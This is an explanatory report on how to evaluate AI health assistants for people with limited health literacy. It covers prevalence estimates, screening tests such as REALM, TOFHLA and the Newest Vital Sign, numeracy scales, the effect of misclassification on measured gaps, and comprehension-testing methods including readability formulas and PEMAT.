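# Evaluating AI assistants for users with limited health literacy

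## Limited health literacy and AI health advice

Health literacy is a person's ability to find, understand and use health information. People use it when they read a prescription label or decide whether a symptom can wait. *What is health literacy*, from the US health policy centre CHCS, lists medication errors, longer hospital stays and higher mortality among the consequences of limited health literacy. Poverty and old age often accompany limited health literacy and probably account for some of these outcomes.

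Many people now ask AI assistants about their health. Here, an assistant is any conversational AI system that answers the public's health questions, whether general-purpose, such as ChatGPT, or built for health. Developers and researchers test these assistants for safety. The tests may miss harm that falls mostly on people with limited health literacy if testers have other users in mind or evaluate only the answers and not how people understand them.

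### What the term covers

*Enhancing the Readability of Online Patient Education Materials Using Large Language Models* (Will, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines health literacy as the ability to understand and use health information to make informed decisions. Survey researchers measure this ability with tests, and whether a person has limited health literacy depends on whether they score below the particular test's cut-off for adequate.

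Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, which in health include doses, risks and test results. It overlaps with health literacy, but the two are not the same. Many people can read every word of a leaflet saying that a drug cuts the risk of stroke from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100, but not understand why another leaflet describes the same drug as halving the risk.

Researchers have often used general reading skill as a stand-in for health literacy, mostly because they had better data on it. The Institute of Medicine's *Health Literacy* (2004) relied partly on a general survey in which about 90 million US adults (47%) could not reliably find and combine information from newspapers, advertisements or forms. *Evaluating the Readability, Accessibility, and Quality of Online Health Information* reports that in 2023, 28% of US adults scored at or below the level at which a person understands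 only simple sentences. Poor reading makes health information hard to use, but even a fluent reader may not know that a "negative" biopsy is good news.

Language proficiency is also distinct from health literacy. A doctor who has just moved to Seoul might fail a health literacy test in Korean. The review *Health literacy in healthy adults* found that people score better when they take the test in their native language, so some low scores partly reflect the language of the test.

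Education predicts health literacy less well than one might expect. In *Health Literacy and Tobacco Use*, a study of mostly poor US smokers, 22.8% of those with low health literacy had not finished high school, compared with 7.5% of those with adequate health literacy. More than three quarters of the low group had therefore finished high school. Among 920 primary care patients in *Health literacy in primary care users from six Spanish autonomous communities*, a third of university graduates scored below sufficient, compared with 45% of those who had not completed primary school. The study found no significant link with education overall, although the least-schooled group had only 40 people. An evaluator who used years of schooling to select people by health literacy would misclassify many of them.

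Intelligence is the hardest of these to separate from health literacy, because a test that asks someone to work out a dose also partly tests reasoning. But much of what health literacy requires is specific knowledge and practice, and someone can reason very well without ever having had to learn what a referral is.

The difficulty of the material matters too. The World Health Organization pairs personal health literacy with "organizational health literacy", the structures and resources that let people get and use health information. On this view, a low score describes a mismatch between a person and what the health system gives them. Changes on either side can fix it, and an assistant that answers health questions is part of the system's side.

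### How common it is

The broadest recent estimate, from the research firm Economist Impact, is that nearly one in four adults across 40 countries lacks basic health literacy (The Week, *Nearly one in four adults lacks basic health literacy*, 2026). Most national surveys give higher figures. *Health literacy in Korea* reports that 60.4% of adults reached the adequate threshold of 30 out of 40 points in 2023, leaving about 40% below it. The National Health Commission's *China reports steady growth of health literacy* (2026) gives a pass rate of 33.69% for 2025, based on 70,451 questionnaires. FREE Policy Briefs' *Health literacy* classes 19.73% of people in Latvia as having sufficient health literacy and 4.63% as having excellent, leaving roughly three quarters below sufficient.

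These figures don't establish that Latvians are about twice as likely as Koreans to struggle with a medicine label, because health literacy measures use different thresholds. More than 200 measures are in use, according to The Week. Even within one test, the reported rate of limited health literacy depends on which score bands are counted. The German survey report *Gesundheitskompetenz der Bevölkerung in Deutschland* scores people from 0 to 100, with cut-offs at 50, 66.67 and 83.33, and counts the two lowest bands, "inadequate" and "problematic", as low. An older European survey, which FREE Policy Briefs cites for comparison, found that on average 12% of people had inadequate health literacy and 35% had problematic health literacy. The European rate was therefore either 12% or 47%, depending on whether the "problematic" band is included.

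Estimates for patients also vary. In the Spanish study, the figure is 7% or 37.5%. HealthDay's *Limited health literacy common in middle aged primary care patients* (2026) reports that among 942 such patients in Chicago, 13.2% had low health literacy and 19.3% had marginal health literacy. A newer European comparison, M-POHL's *HLS24*, is forthcoming and covers 22 countries, with fieldwork planned from July 2024 to June 2026.

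The figure readers will see most often is that 36% of US adults have only basic or below basic health literacy. It comes from a 2003 national assessment, whose first health literacy results were published in *The Health Literacy of America's Adults* (Kutner, Greenberg and colleagues, 2006). Will and colleagues were still quoting the 36% figure in 2025. The same assessment found 12% of adults "proficient", according to Michigan State University's *National measures of health literacy*, and the claim that 88% of Americans have inadequate health literacy seems to come from counting everyone else. That 88% includes a large intermediate group as well as people who have real trouble. The 36% figure is more sensible, but it describes adults of more than twenty years ago.

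The surveys agree more on who has limited health literacy than on how many people do. In Korea, 70.5% of people in their twenties had adequate health literacy, compared with 36.0% of those aged 70 or over. The rate was 66.3% in the high-income group and 54.4% in the low-income group, and it was 11 points lower in rural districts than in urban ones. China's urban-rural gap is about 6 points. For the United States, *Potential health literacy resources for health plans* lists older people, non-native English speakers, racial and ethnic minorities, and people with chronic conditions or low incomes. Many of these people also have more health problems to ask about.

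### Who asks assistants about health, and what they ask

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of US adults said in June 2026 that they used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) gives a similar figure, 32% in the past year. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026) cites OpenAI's count of over 230 million people worldwide who ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week.

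A quarter of US adults use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, according to Pew Research Center, and 20% use them to understand lab results. Another use, reported by 15%, is getting help deciding whether to see a doctor, where a misunderstanding would probably do the most harm. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) classifies over 500,000 conversations with Microsoft's assistant from January 2026. Nearly one in five concerned the user's own or a relative's symptoms, results or conditions. Of the conversations about symptoms and health concerns, 12.8% asked for a plain-language explanation of a lab or imaging result. About one in seven of the personal queries were on behalf of someone else, such as a child or an ageing parent. In those cases, the relevant health literacy may be the carer's rather than the patient's.

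It isn't clear how many of these users have limited health literacy, but demographics suggest a smaller share than in the general population. Pew Research Center's *Asian Americans and younger adults are among the most likely* reports that 44% of college graduates use AI for health, compared with 23% of people with a high school education or less. Among people aged 65 and over, 17% do.

But demographics are a poor proxy for health literacy, as the education figures showed, and one study that measured it directly found the opposite pattern. *Are older adults using ChatGPT for medical advice?* (Reading Turchioe, Shamnath and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 574 US adults aged 50 and over. Of those with inadequate health literacy, 79% had asked ChatGPT for medical information, against 60% of the rest. After adjustment for education, income and other traits, their odds of having done so were 2.36 times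 as high, with a wide confidence interval of 1.30 to 4.52. People with a degree also had higher odds. This evidence is limited, because the participants came from an online panel and the paper is inconsistent about how many had adequate health literacy (71% in the text, about 80% implied by the table). Still, it is a reason not to assume that people with limited health literacy avoid AI assistants. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, a trial with recent ChatGPT users, 17.4% of the 592 people analysed had limited or marginal health literacy on a screening question.

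### From question to action

Literacy can affect what the user writes, what the assistant answers, what the user understands, and what the user does. Suppose a 68-year-old woman has started new blood pressure tablets and now feels faint when she stands up.

She has to describe the problem. If she doesn't connect the tablets with the faintness, she may not mention them, and even a very good assistant will then answer as if she takes no medicine, unless it asks whether she does.

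The assistant's answer can then vary with how she wrote, and with any attempt to simplify. Simplifying can also introduce errors. Will and colleagues had mid-2024 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude rewrite 60 patient leaflets at a fifth-grade reading level, and found 4 inaccuracies in the 180 rewrites. One leaflet explained that certain small growths in the breast can sometimes be painful, but Claude wrote that they "won't hurt you". Current models are much better, but simplifying a text still involves deciding what to leave out, and a reader who needs the simpler version will find it hard to notice what is missing.

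The user then has to understand the answer. "Don't stop the tablets suddenly, but contact your doctor today if you faint" contains a prohibition, a condition and a deadline, and she might take in only "contact your doctor" or only "don't stop". Liu and Liu describe a "verification gap", in which people without clinical training cannot check a model's answers, and consider it especially hazardous for people with limited health literacy.

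How a user acts on health advice depends on more than whether she understands it. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that personal health questions rise in the evening and at night, when doctors' offices are usually closed. A user may understand the answer and still not know whom to call at eleven o'clock at night.

Small differences at each step can add up. In an invented example, people with adequate health literacy get through each of the four steps safely 95% of the time, and people with limited health literacy 90%. If the steps are independent, 81.5% of the first group (0.95⁴) and 65.6% of the second (0.90⁴) reach a safe action, so a 5-point gap at each step becomes a gap of about 16 points overall. In practice, the steps aren't independent. A pharmacist may catch a mistake, which would shrink the gap, or a vague question may produce an answer that is also harder to follow, which would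 widen it.

### What an average can hide

A safety evaluation, usually done before release, tests how often an assistant's behaviour could cause harm. In a common form, testers ask the assistant a set of health questions, have doctors or another language model score the answers against written criteria, and report the share that were unsafe. This covers the second of the four points. Evaluators can also cover the third by having people read the answers and counting how often they seriously misunderstand them, but a single overall rate can still be misleading.

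Suppose that 20% of users have limited health literacy and seriously misunderstand 15% of the answers they get, while everyone else misunderstands 3%. If both groups ask equally often, then out of 1,000 answers 200 go to the smaller group, which misunderstands 30 of them, and 800 go to the larger group, which misunderstands 24. In general, with *p* for the smaller group's share of users and *a* and *b* for the two rates of misunderstanding:

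average = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* = 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.03 = 0.054

The average misunderstanding rate is 5.4%, but the smaller group, one user in five, has a rate of 15% and accounts for 30 of the 54 misunderstandings (56%). A developer who had set the release threshold at an average below 6% would still release this assistant.

The 15% and 3% are made up, but the 20% is close to the 17.4% in the trial of ChatGPT users. The result also depends on whom the testers recruit. With the two rates held fixed:

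| Test users with limited health literacy | Average rate of serious misunderstanding | Their share of all misunderstandings |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 0% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 21% |
| 20% | 5.4% | 56% |
| 36% | 7.3% | 74% |

The assistant is the same in every row. It looks safest when the testers have recruited nobody who struggles with it.

An average can also improve without any benefit to the group that misunderstands answers more often. If the developer halves the larger group's rate, from 3% to 1.5%, the average drops from 5.4% to 4.2%. But the smaller group still misunderstands 15% of its answers, and now accounts for 71% of all misunderstandings. Liu and Liu propose that those who monitor assistants report rates of unsafe guidance separately for each group, which would reveal this problem if health literacy is one of the ways they group users.

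Testers cannot calculate the two rates from the average alone. The average would also be 5.4% if every user misunderstood 5.4% of answers, or if the smaller group misunderstood 27% and the larger group none. To tell these cases apart, testers have to know which users have limited health literacy and count their misunderstandings separately.

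## Measuring a person's health literacy and numeracy

Testers can find out which users have limited health literacy by giving them a task and marking it, or by asking them how hard they find such tasks. Asking is usually quicker, but it identifies quite different people than marking does. Even two marked tests often differ in which people they place below the "adequate" level.

### Tests that people take

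The Rapid Estimate of Adult Literacy in Medicine (REALM) tests only reading aloud. The person reads 66 health words, ordered from easy to hard, and an interviewer counts how many they pronounce correctly. A short version in *Personal Health Literacy Measurement Tools*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), has seven words: behavior, exercise, menopause, rectal, antibiotics, anemia and jaundice. The interviewer moves on if the person spends more than five seconds on a word. AHRQ equates a score of 7 with a high-school reading level, and warns that people who score 1 to 3 may not be able to read a prescription label.

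People can pronounce "jaundice" without knowing that it turns the skin yellow. The Short Assessment of Health Literacy, which AHRQ also distributes, therefore tests comprehension as well as pronunciation. The person reads a word such as "kidney" aloud, then says whether "urine" or "fever" is closer in meaning, and gets the point only if both parts are right. The test has 18 words and takes two or three minutes. A score of 14 or below suggests low health literacy.

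The Test of Functional Health Literacy in Adults (TOFHLA) measures comprehension of longer texts. Its designers removed every fifth to seventh word from passages of medical text, and the person chooses from four options to fill each of the 50 gaps. An invented example is "Do not ___ anything for six hours before your X-ray", with the options *eat*, *ear*, *early* and *read*. Another 17 questions involve numbers. According to *Low health literacy predicts decline in physical function among older adults*, these questions use materials that patients encounter, such as a prescription label, an appointment slip and a test result.

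The full TOFHLA takes about 20 minutes, so many researchers use a short form, the S-TOFHLA, which has 36 gaps to fill in across two passages. One passage explains how to prepare for a stomach X-ray, and the other comes from an application for Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. *Assessing the Impact of Health Literacy on Education Retention of Stroke Patients* puts the passages at fourth-grade and tenth-grade reading levels. The original short form, introduced in *Development of a brief test to measure functional health literacy* (1999), also had four number questions, but researchers often leave these out, so someone can get full marks and still be unable to work out a dose.

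The Newest Vital Sign tests reading and arithmetic with six questions about the label on a tub of ice cream. The label lists four servings of 250 calories each, and the interviewer first asks how many calories are in the whole tub (1,000). Another question is how much saturated fat someone would eat each day without the ice cream if they now eat 42 grams, including the fat in one serving. A serving has 9 grams, so the answer is 33 grams. For the last two questions, the person being tested imagines having several allergies, including one to peanuts, and has to say whether the ice cream is safe to eat and, if not, why. It isn't safe, because the ingredients include peanut oil.

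*Quick Assessment of Literacy in Primary Care* (Weiss, Mays and colleagues, 2005) compared the Newest Vital Sign with the TOFHLA in 250 English-speaking patients in Arizona. Everyone with a limited TOFHLA score got fewer than four questions right, but so did 36% of the patients with an adequate score. With a stricter cut-off of fewer than two, the test caught 72% of the limited group and wrongly flagged 13% of the others. It was still much better than years of schooling at identifying limited literacy. The chance that a randomly chosen patient with limited literacy would score lower than one with adequate literacy was 88% for the Newest Vital Sign and 72% for education. For the Spanish version of the test, it was also 72%.

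### Questions about how hard people find things

The Single Item Literacy Screener is a single question about how often a person needs help reading written material from a doctor or pharmacy. Answers of "sometimes", "often" or "always" count as a sign of limited reading ability. Morris, MacLean and colleagues (2006), in *The Single Item Literacy Screener*, put the question to 999 adults with diabetes in and around Vermont and then gave them the S-TOFHLA. The question identified 54% of the people with limited reading ability on the S-TOFHLA and wrongly flagged 17% of the others.

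Another common question is "How confident are you filling out medical forms by yourself?" In *Psychometric properties and validation of short health literacy screening*, treating an answer of "somewhat" or less as a sign of low health literacy identified 48% of the people who had it and wrongly flagged 32% of the rest, which is only a little better than chance. Combining questions doesn't always help. *Deploying a Fotonovela to Combat Methamphetamine Abuse among South Africans* used three questions that researchers had developed with US veterans, including the one about forms, and found that the answers were barely correlated. Their internal consistency was 0.25, and researchers usually want at least 0.70.

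The European Health Literacy Survey questionnaire (HLS-EU) has 47 questions about how easy or difficult people find health-related tasks. A typical one, quoted in *Segmenting Preventive Health Behavior*, is "How easy is it for you to understand what your doctor says to you?" The standard score runs from 0 to 50. The German survey described earlier uses a 100-point scale, with cut-offs at about the same relative positions.

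Shorter forms have 16 or 6 questions and set different cut-offs for "sufficient" health literacy. The 16-question form gives a point for each "fairly easy" or "very easy" answer and requires 13 points. In the 6-question form, as *Exploring the Relationship Between Susceptibility to Health Misinformation and Vaccine Hesitancy* describes it, answers score from 1 to 4 and the average must be above 3. Someone who answers "fairly easy" to everything gets full marks on the 16-question form, but averages exactly 3 on the 6-question form and counts as having "problematic" health literacy.

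The cut-offs and times below come from Morris and colleagues, Weiss and colleagues, *Measurement Variation Across Health Literacy Assessments* (Haun, Luther and colleagues, 2012), and *Health literacy measurement* (Jessup, Beauchamp and colleagues).

| Instrument | Score range | Below adequate | Lowest band | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0–66 | 0–60 | 0–44 | under 3 minutes |
| TOFHLA | 0–100 | 0–74 | 0–59 | 18–22 minutes |
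| S-TOFHLA (36 gaps) | 0–36 | 0–22 | 0–16 | 7 minutes |
| Newest Vital Sign | 0–6 | 0–3 | 0–1 | about 3 minutes |
| Single Item Literacy Screener | 1–5 | 3–5 (high is worse) | none | one question |
| HLS-EU, 47 questions | 0–50 | 0–33 | 0–25 | 20–30 minutes |

### Numeracy

Most of these instruments test numeracy only lightly or not at all, so an evaluation that involves doses or risks needs a separate numeracy scale. The Schwartz scale has three questions, one of which asks what percentage of tickets win a car if 1 in 1,000 does (the answer is 0.1%). The Lipkus scale adds eight more, most of them about health risks, such as which of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 is the biggest risk.

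Many people find the Lipkus scale easy. In *Health numeracy in Japan*, respondents took about five minutes to complete it and got nearly 90% of answers right, although nearly 30% of respondents failed to convert a fraction to a percentage. *Understanding Health Risk Comprehension* notes that other studies have also found scores bunched near the top. The scale can therefore identify people who struggle but can't distinguish average from good numeracy, which matters less when the aim is to find people with limited numeracy.

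The four questions of the Berlin Numeracy Test, by contrast, are too hard for many people in the general population, who get none or one right. *Worry, Risk Perception, and Controllability Predict Intentions Toward COVID-19 Preventive Behaviors* gives an example: if someone throws a five-sided die 50 times, how many times will it show an odd number, on average? Three of the five sides are odd, so the answer is 30. In an adaptive version of the test, a right answer leads to a harder question and a wrong one to an easier question. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* reports advice to add another numeracy test in general samples, because the Berlin test alone distinguishes poorly among people with low numeracy. For online samples, *How Do People Process Different Representations of Statistical Information* used a recommended seven-question combination of the Berlin and Schwartz questions.

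On the Subjective Numeracy Scale, people rate themselves from 1 to 6 on eight questions, such as "How good are you at working with percentages?", instead of doing arithmetic. The score is the average of their ratings. Four of the questions concern ability, and the other four concern whether people prefer numbers or words, so someone who is good at arithmetic but dislikes statistics gets a lower score. According to *Limitations of the S-TOFHLA in measuring poor numeracy*, the scale has no generally accepted cut-off, and the study split its participants at the median instead. A median split labels about half of any sample as low, however numerate the sample is. The other numeracy scales have no standard cut-off either, so an evaluator should choose one before seeing the results.

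### How far the instruments agree

Haun and colleagues gave 378 US veterans the S-TOFHLA, the REALM and the BRIEF, a set of four self-rating questions. The S-TOFHLA classified 83% as having adequate health literacy, compared with 63% on the REALM and 43% on the BRIEF. An evaluator recruiting people with limited health literacy from this group would have found 63 using the S-TOFHLA, 138 using the REALM or 214 using the BRIEF.

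Of the veterans, 37% scored in the same band on all three instruments, nearly all of them in the adequate band. Only 12 veterans (3%) scored in the same below-adequate band on all three. The two marked tests correlated at 0.61 with each other, and the BRIEF correlated at about 0.4 with each.

In the study by Jessup and colleagues, 43 patients at a Melbourne hospital completed the TOFHLA, the Newest Vital Sign, the HLS-EU and another long self-rating questionnaire. The average TOFHLA score was 86 out of 100, well within the adequate range, while the average on the Newest Vital Sign was just under 3 out of 6, which suggests possible limited literacy. The Newest Vital Sign had a correlation of 0.60 with each part of the TOFHLA and 0.07 with the health care questions of the HLS-EU. With so few patients, the true value of the second correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.35, but even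 0.35 is low for two measures that are supposed to capture the same ability.

The tests give different results for several reasons. Pronouncing a word, following a paragraph and subtracting 9 from 42 are separate skills, and people can have one without another. The cut-offs also differ in strictness. For example, 36% of patients with adequate TOFHLA scores fell below four on the Newest Vital Sign. The tests also work best over different ranges of ability. More than 60% of the Melbourne patients scored near the top of each part of the TOFHLA, while 18% scored at the bottom of the Newest Vital Sign, which can't distinguish low from very low ability.

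A more basic difference between self-ratings and marked tests is that self-ratings can reflect the help a person gets. A man whose wife reads all his hospital letters may honestly answer that he finds them easy to deal with. Jessup and colleagues count this as an advantage, since help from others affects how people manage. This is useful if the evaluator wants to know how someone copes in ordinary life, but if the man uses an assistant alone on his phone, his own reading probably matters more.

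No independent standard exists to settle these disagreements. Tufts Medical Center's *Health Literacy Tool Shed*, an online catalogue of instruments, notes that developers mostly check new instruments against the TOFHLA and REALM. A new test can agree well with both and still miss the parts of health literacy that neither covers, such as judging whether a source is reliable.

### Shame and refusal

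Many people hide that they read poorly. Morris and colleagues suggest that shame is one reason their question missed so many people with limited reading ability. Others may not realise they need help, or may not understand the question. All three make people's literacy look better than it is when they rate it themselves.

Embarrassment tends to lower scores on a marked test. Weiss (2018), in *The Newest Vital Sign*, advises against testing people in groups, because anxiety about failing in front of others could make them do worse. If a participant gets stuck, the interviewer should say something like "That's fine" and go on. In AHRQ's script for the short REALM, the interviewer begins by explaining that health care providers often use words that patients don't understand, which puts the blame on the providers.

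Some people avoid health literacy tests. Boston University's *How Do We Measure Health Literacy?* (2012) summarises a study of veterans by Griffin and colleagues that estimated how non-participants would have scored. With those estimates included, the share of people with less than adequate health literacy rose from 15% to 21% on the S-TOFHLA and from 21% to 39% on REALM. If people with limited health literacy also avoid studies of AI assistants, those who take part may be more confident than those who stay away. In *Identifying Limited Health Literacy*, the Center for Health Care Strategies (CHCS) recommends getting full consent, testing outside the clinic and paying people properly for their time.

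### Testing online or by voice

Most studies of assistants recruit people online, where the Newest Vital Sign is harder to use than its six questions suggest. Weiss advises against having people read the questions and write the answers themselves, because the reading and writing make the test harder. In two studies that tried this, only about half of the participants finished. A computer version with a recorded voice, developed by Health Canada, worked much better. Of 222 people who took both the computer and interview versions, 8% scored in different bands on the two, and only three scored adequate on one and below adequate on the other.

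Researchers use written online versions of these tests even though the tests were designed for an interviewer to give. *Health literacy as a moderator of menu labeling effects on fast-food ordering* reports an internal consistency of 0.75 for one online version, compared with 0.76 in the original study. The answers are therefore about as consistent with each other online, but this doesn't establish that the online version would identify the same people with limited health literacy as an interviewer would. *Making decisions about health information on social media* used only the first four questions because the allergy questions work best in person. People taking a test at home can also ask an AI assistant for the answers, which will almost certainly be right. This is a particular concern when the participants are assistant users.

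The S-TOFHLA is easier to give on a screen than REALM, which needs someone to listen to people read words aloud. People taking the S-TOFHLA only choose words from a list within a time limit, and at least one chatbot study has used it. RTI International (2020) offers a ten-question skills test, designed for the web, that includes searching for health information on a computer. Its developers did not validate it on paper or by telephone. *A new adaptive testing algorithm for shortening health literacy assessments* tested eight numeracy questions, adapted from the Lipkus scale, on people online and in clinics and found an internal consistency of 0.70.

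Evaluators can score how well a person looks for information on a computer, but many digital health literacy scales rely on self-ratings. *Perceptions of Health Misinformation on Social Media*, for example, asked people how confident they were of finding helpful health resources online. Délétroz, Bodenmann and Gagnon (2026) reviewed self-rated questionnaires like this, and most AI literacy scales also use self-ratings. For evaluating an assistant, it is probably more useful to watch whether participants can open it, type a question and ask a follow-up.

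Self-ratings are easy to collect by voice because an interviewer can read the questions out. But using a voice assistant requires people to understand speech rather than read. Morris and colleagues classed 26 people as having limited reading ability because poor sight or another impairment prevented them from taking the S-TOFHLA. That makes sense for leaflets, but a blind person who follows speech easily may have no difficulty with a voice assistant. The BRIEF has one question about spoken information, on how often people have trouble understanding what they are told about their condition, but it is still a self-rating.

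### What misclassification does to the results

When a quick screener puts people in the wrong group, the groups become more alike and the literacy gap looks smaller than it is. Let *P* be the share of flagged people who really have limited health literacy (the positive predictive value), and *N* the share of the remaining people who really have adequate health literacy (the negative predictive value). As before, *a* and *b* are the rates of serious misunderstanding among people with limited health literacy and among everyone else. Then:

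rate in the flagged group = *P* × *a* + (1 − *P*) × *b*

rate in the other group = (1 − *N*) × *a* + *N* × *b*

observed gap = (*P* + *N* − 1) × (*a* − *b*)

With *a* = 30% and *b* = 10%, the true gap is 20 points. If *P* = 0.6 and *N* = 0.9, the flagged group misunderstands 22% of answers and the other group 12%, so the observed gap is only 10 points.

Real screeners can do worse. Morris and colleagues found *P* = 0.40 and *N* = 0.90 for their question, which would reduce the 20-point gap to 6 points and put the flagged group's rate at 18%. A developer who had promised to keep serious misunderstanding below 20% in every literacy group would appear to have done so, although the true rate among people with limited health literacy is 30%.

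Counting only "often" and "always" as positive answers would raise *P* to about 0.6 and leave *N* at about 0.87, so the gap would appear as 9 or 10 points. But the question would then identify only 30% of the people with limited reading ability, so an evaluator would have to screen many more people to fill the group.

*P* and *N* also depend on how common limited health literacy is in the sample. With the original cut-off and the same error rates, a sample in which 5% of people had limited health literacy would have a *P* of only 0.14, and the 20-point gap would shrink to about 2 points. In a sample with 40%, the gap would appear as about 8 points. For the same reason, screeners give poor estimates of how common limited health literacy is. This screener would flag 17% of people in a group where nobody had it. If the screening question in the trial of ChatGPT users had similar error rates,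 its figure of 17.4% is very weak evidence of how many of them really had limited health literacy.

An evaluator who knows *P* and *N* can estimate the true gap by dividing the observed gap by (*P* + *N* − 1). The uncertainty grows by the same factor, so an observed gap of 6 points, give or take 4, becomes 20 points, give or take 13. The formula also assumes that misclassified people misunderstand as often as the rest of their true group, which may be wrong. In the Vermont study, 44 of the 78 people whom the question missed had marginal rather than inadequate reading ability. If they misunderstand less often than the people it identified, misclassification shrinks the observed gap less than the formula predicts. If people who hide their difficulties also avoid asking the assistant to explain, misclassification could shrink the gap more. Calculating *P* and *N* this way also treats the S-TOFHLA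 as fully accurate, although it often disagrees with other tests.

### Which instrument to use

The Newest Vital Sign is probably the best single choice for a study in which an interviewer can sit with each participant. It tests reading and numeracy in three minutes, although its usual cut-off flags many people for limited literacy who do well on the TOFHLA. The TOFHLA is worth the 20 minutes it takes if the evaluator wants to compare people with low and very low literacy.

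Researchers can use the S-TOFHLA in online studies of an assistant's written answers, ideally with someone supervising by video. If the answers contain doses, risks or test results, participants should also take a numeracy scale. The Schwartz or Lipkus questions are enough to identify people who struggle with numbers, and the combined Berlin and Schwartz questions suit a study of the full range of numeracy. For a voice assistant, numeracy questions read aloud are a better start than any reading test, but they don't measure how well people follow spoken advice.

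The HLS-EU is useful for comparing participants with respondents to the national surveys that use it. However, it is a poor way to choose people for a comprehension study, because its scores were almost unrelated to performance in Melbourne.

A developer monitoring a live product with very many users may be able to ask each user only one question. In that case, a few hundred of those users should also take a scored test, so that the developer can estimate *P* and *N* for the assistant's own users instead of using values from diabetes patients in Vermont.

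## Testing whether a person has understood

An evaluator who knows which users have limited health literacy still has to find out what those users understand from an answer. In a comprehension test, people show what they have understood by answering questions, restating the information or demonstrating what they would do. Some other common methods don't involve readers, and others only ask readers how easy they found the text.

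To follow an ordinary medicine label instruction such as "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily", a person has to work out that it means four tablets a day. The table shows how eight methods would apply to this instruction, ordered roughly from the weakest evidence of understanding to the strongest.

| Method | Applied to the label |
|---|---|
| Readability formula | Software counts words, sentences and syllables |
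| Expert checklist | A professional checks for features such as everyday words |
| Self-rated ease | The reader says how easy the line was to understand |
| Multiple choice | The reader picks the daily total from 2, 4, 6 or 8 |
| Gap-filling | The reader completes "Take two ___ by mouth twice daily" |
| Free recall | The reader puts the label away and writes down what it said |
| Teach-back | The reader explains in their own words how to take the tablets |
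| Demonstration | The reader puts one day's tablets into a pill box |

### Readability formulas

A readability score is a school grade that software computes from the length of words and sentences. The most common formula, Flesch-Kincaid, comes from a report for the US Navy by Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, which adapted older formulas for enlisted personnel:

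grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The label has 7 words and 9 syllables in one sentence, so its grade is:

0.39 × 7 + 11.8 × (9 ÷ 7) − 15.59 = 2.3

By this measure, a second grader could read the label. The score would be the same if the label said "ten tablets" or if its words were in reverse order. With "Take four tablets a day, two in the morning and two at night", the reader doesn't have to do the arithmetic, but this version is rated harder to read, at 3.1, because it is longer.

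The SMOG formula (Simple Measure of Gobbledygook), which G. Harry McLaughlin published in 1969, counts only long words. With *P* for the number of words of three or more syllables and *S* for the number of sentences:

grade = 1.0430 × √(30 × *P* ÷ *S*) + 3.1291

An answer with 24 long words in 15 sentences has a SMOG score of 10.4. Both versions of the label have no long words and score 3.1, the lowest possible, although McLaughlin designed the formula for samples of 30 sentences. SMOG counts "medication" as a hard word but not "stent."

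Readability formulas can also place the same text several grades apart, as AHRQ's *Tip 6. Use Caution With Readability Formulas for Quality Reports* warns. In July 2026, Chen, Zhao and colleagues put 17 questions about a hormonal cause of high blood pressure to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity (*Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions*, 2026). The assistants' median grades ran from 13.3 to 15.3 on Flesch-Kincaid and from 17.2 to 19.9 on the Coleman-Liau index, which counts letters instead of syllables. Perplexity's answers were the easiest by Flesch-Kincaid and ChatGPT's were the easiest by SMOG, so either company could have chosen a formula that ranked its assistant first.

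All these scores are far above the sixth-grade level that the American Medical Association recommends for patient materials. But the researchers didn't ask for simple language, and the name of the disease, primary aldosteronism, raises the score each time it appears, even in an answer that explains it well.

Readability formulas also measure a sentence from one full stop to the next, so a bulleted list can look like one very long sentence. Yet Our Languages' *Readability formulas, programs and tools*, from the Canadian government, points out that lists usually help readers. Assistants use many lists, so their scores depend partly on how the evaluator cleans up the text first.

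A very high score is still a useful warning that a text may be too hard, but using a low score as a target is riskier. In *Toolkit Part 7*, written for the US agency that runs Medicare, Jeanne McGee cautions that grade-level requirements can do harm. The advice from the earlier example, "Don't stop the tablets suddenly, but contact your doctor today if you faint", scores 6.7 on Flesch-Kincaid. Shortening it to "Don't stop the tablets. Contact your doctor." lowers the score to 2.6, but the reader no longer learns when to call or how urgent it is. A developer who trains an assistant to reach a fifth-grade score could reward cuts like this.

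### Expert checklists

A professional can use a checklist to look for things that a formula can't count. The best known is the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT). According to AHRQ's *What Is the PEMAT?*, the version for printed materials has 17 items on understandability (whether people can process and explain the main messages) and 7 on actionability (whether they can tell what to do). The rater agrees or disagrees with each item, and the score is the percentage of applicable items that the material meets. One item is that readers don't have to do calculations, so the tablet label would lose a point.

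PEMAT doesn't measure accuracy, so a leaflet that gives the wrong dose in clear, friendly language can get full marks. AHRQ also says that a good score doesn't guarantee that a material will work for a particular group of patients, and recommends testing it with some of them.

PEMAT's developers compared its scores with how well 47 adults understood 12 leaflets and videos. People answered 76% of comprehension questions correctly for the materials that PEMAT rated understandable, and 75% for those it rated poorly understandable. The actionability score was more closely related to comprehension, with 76% correct for materials with a high score and 63% for the others. The developers had looked for participants with little schooling, but all 47 had adequate health literacy on the S-TOFHLA. These participants may have understood confusing materials that other readers would not have, so the understandability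 score could still be useful for people with limited health literacy, but this study can't confirm that.

High agreement between raters doesn't show that patients will understand a text. In *Evaluating ChatGPT’s Effectiveness for Arabic Dry Mouth Patient Education*, two experts using PEMAT agreed on 94.1% of their ratings, but both were specialists, and specialists can easily overlook the same word that a patient wouldn't know.

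Most research on AI-simplified health information does not test whether laypeople understand it. In *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, Krenn, Loder and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 studies in which language models rewrote leaflets and similar texts. All 31 used readability formulas. Six also had experts judge whether the results were understandable, but none asked laypeople.

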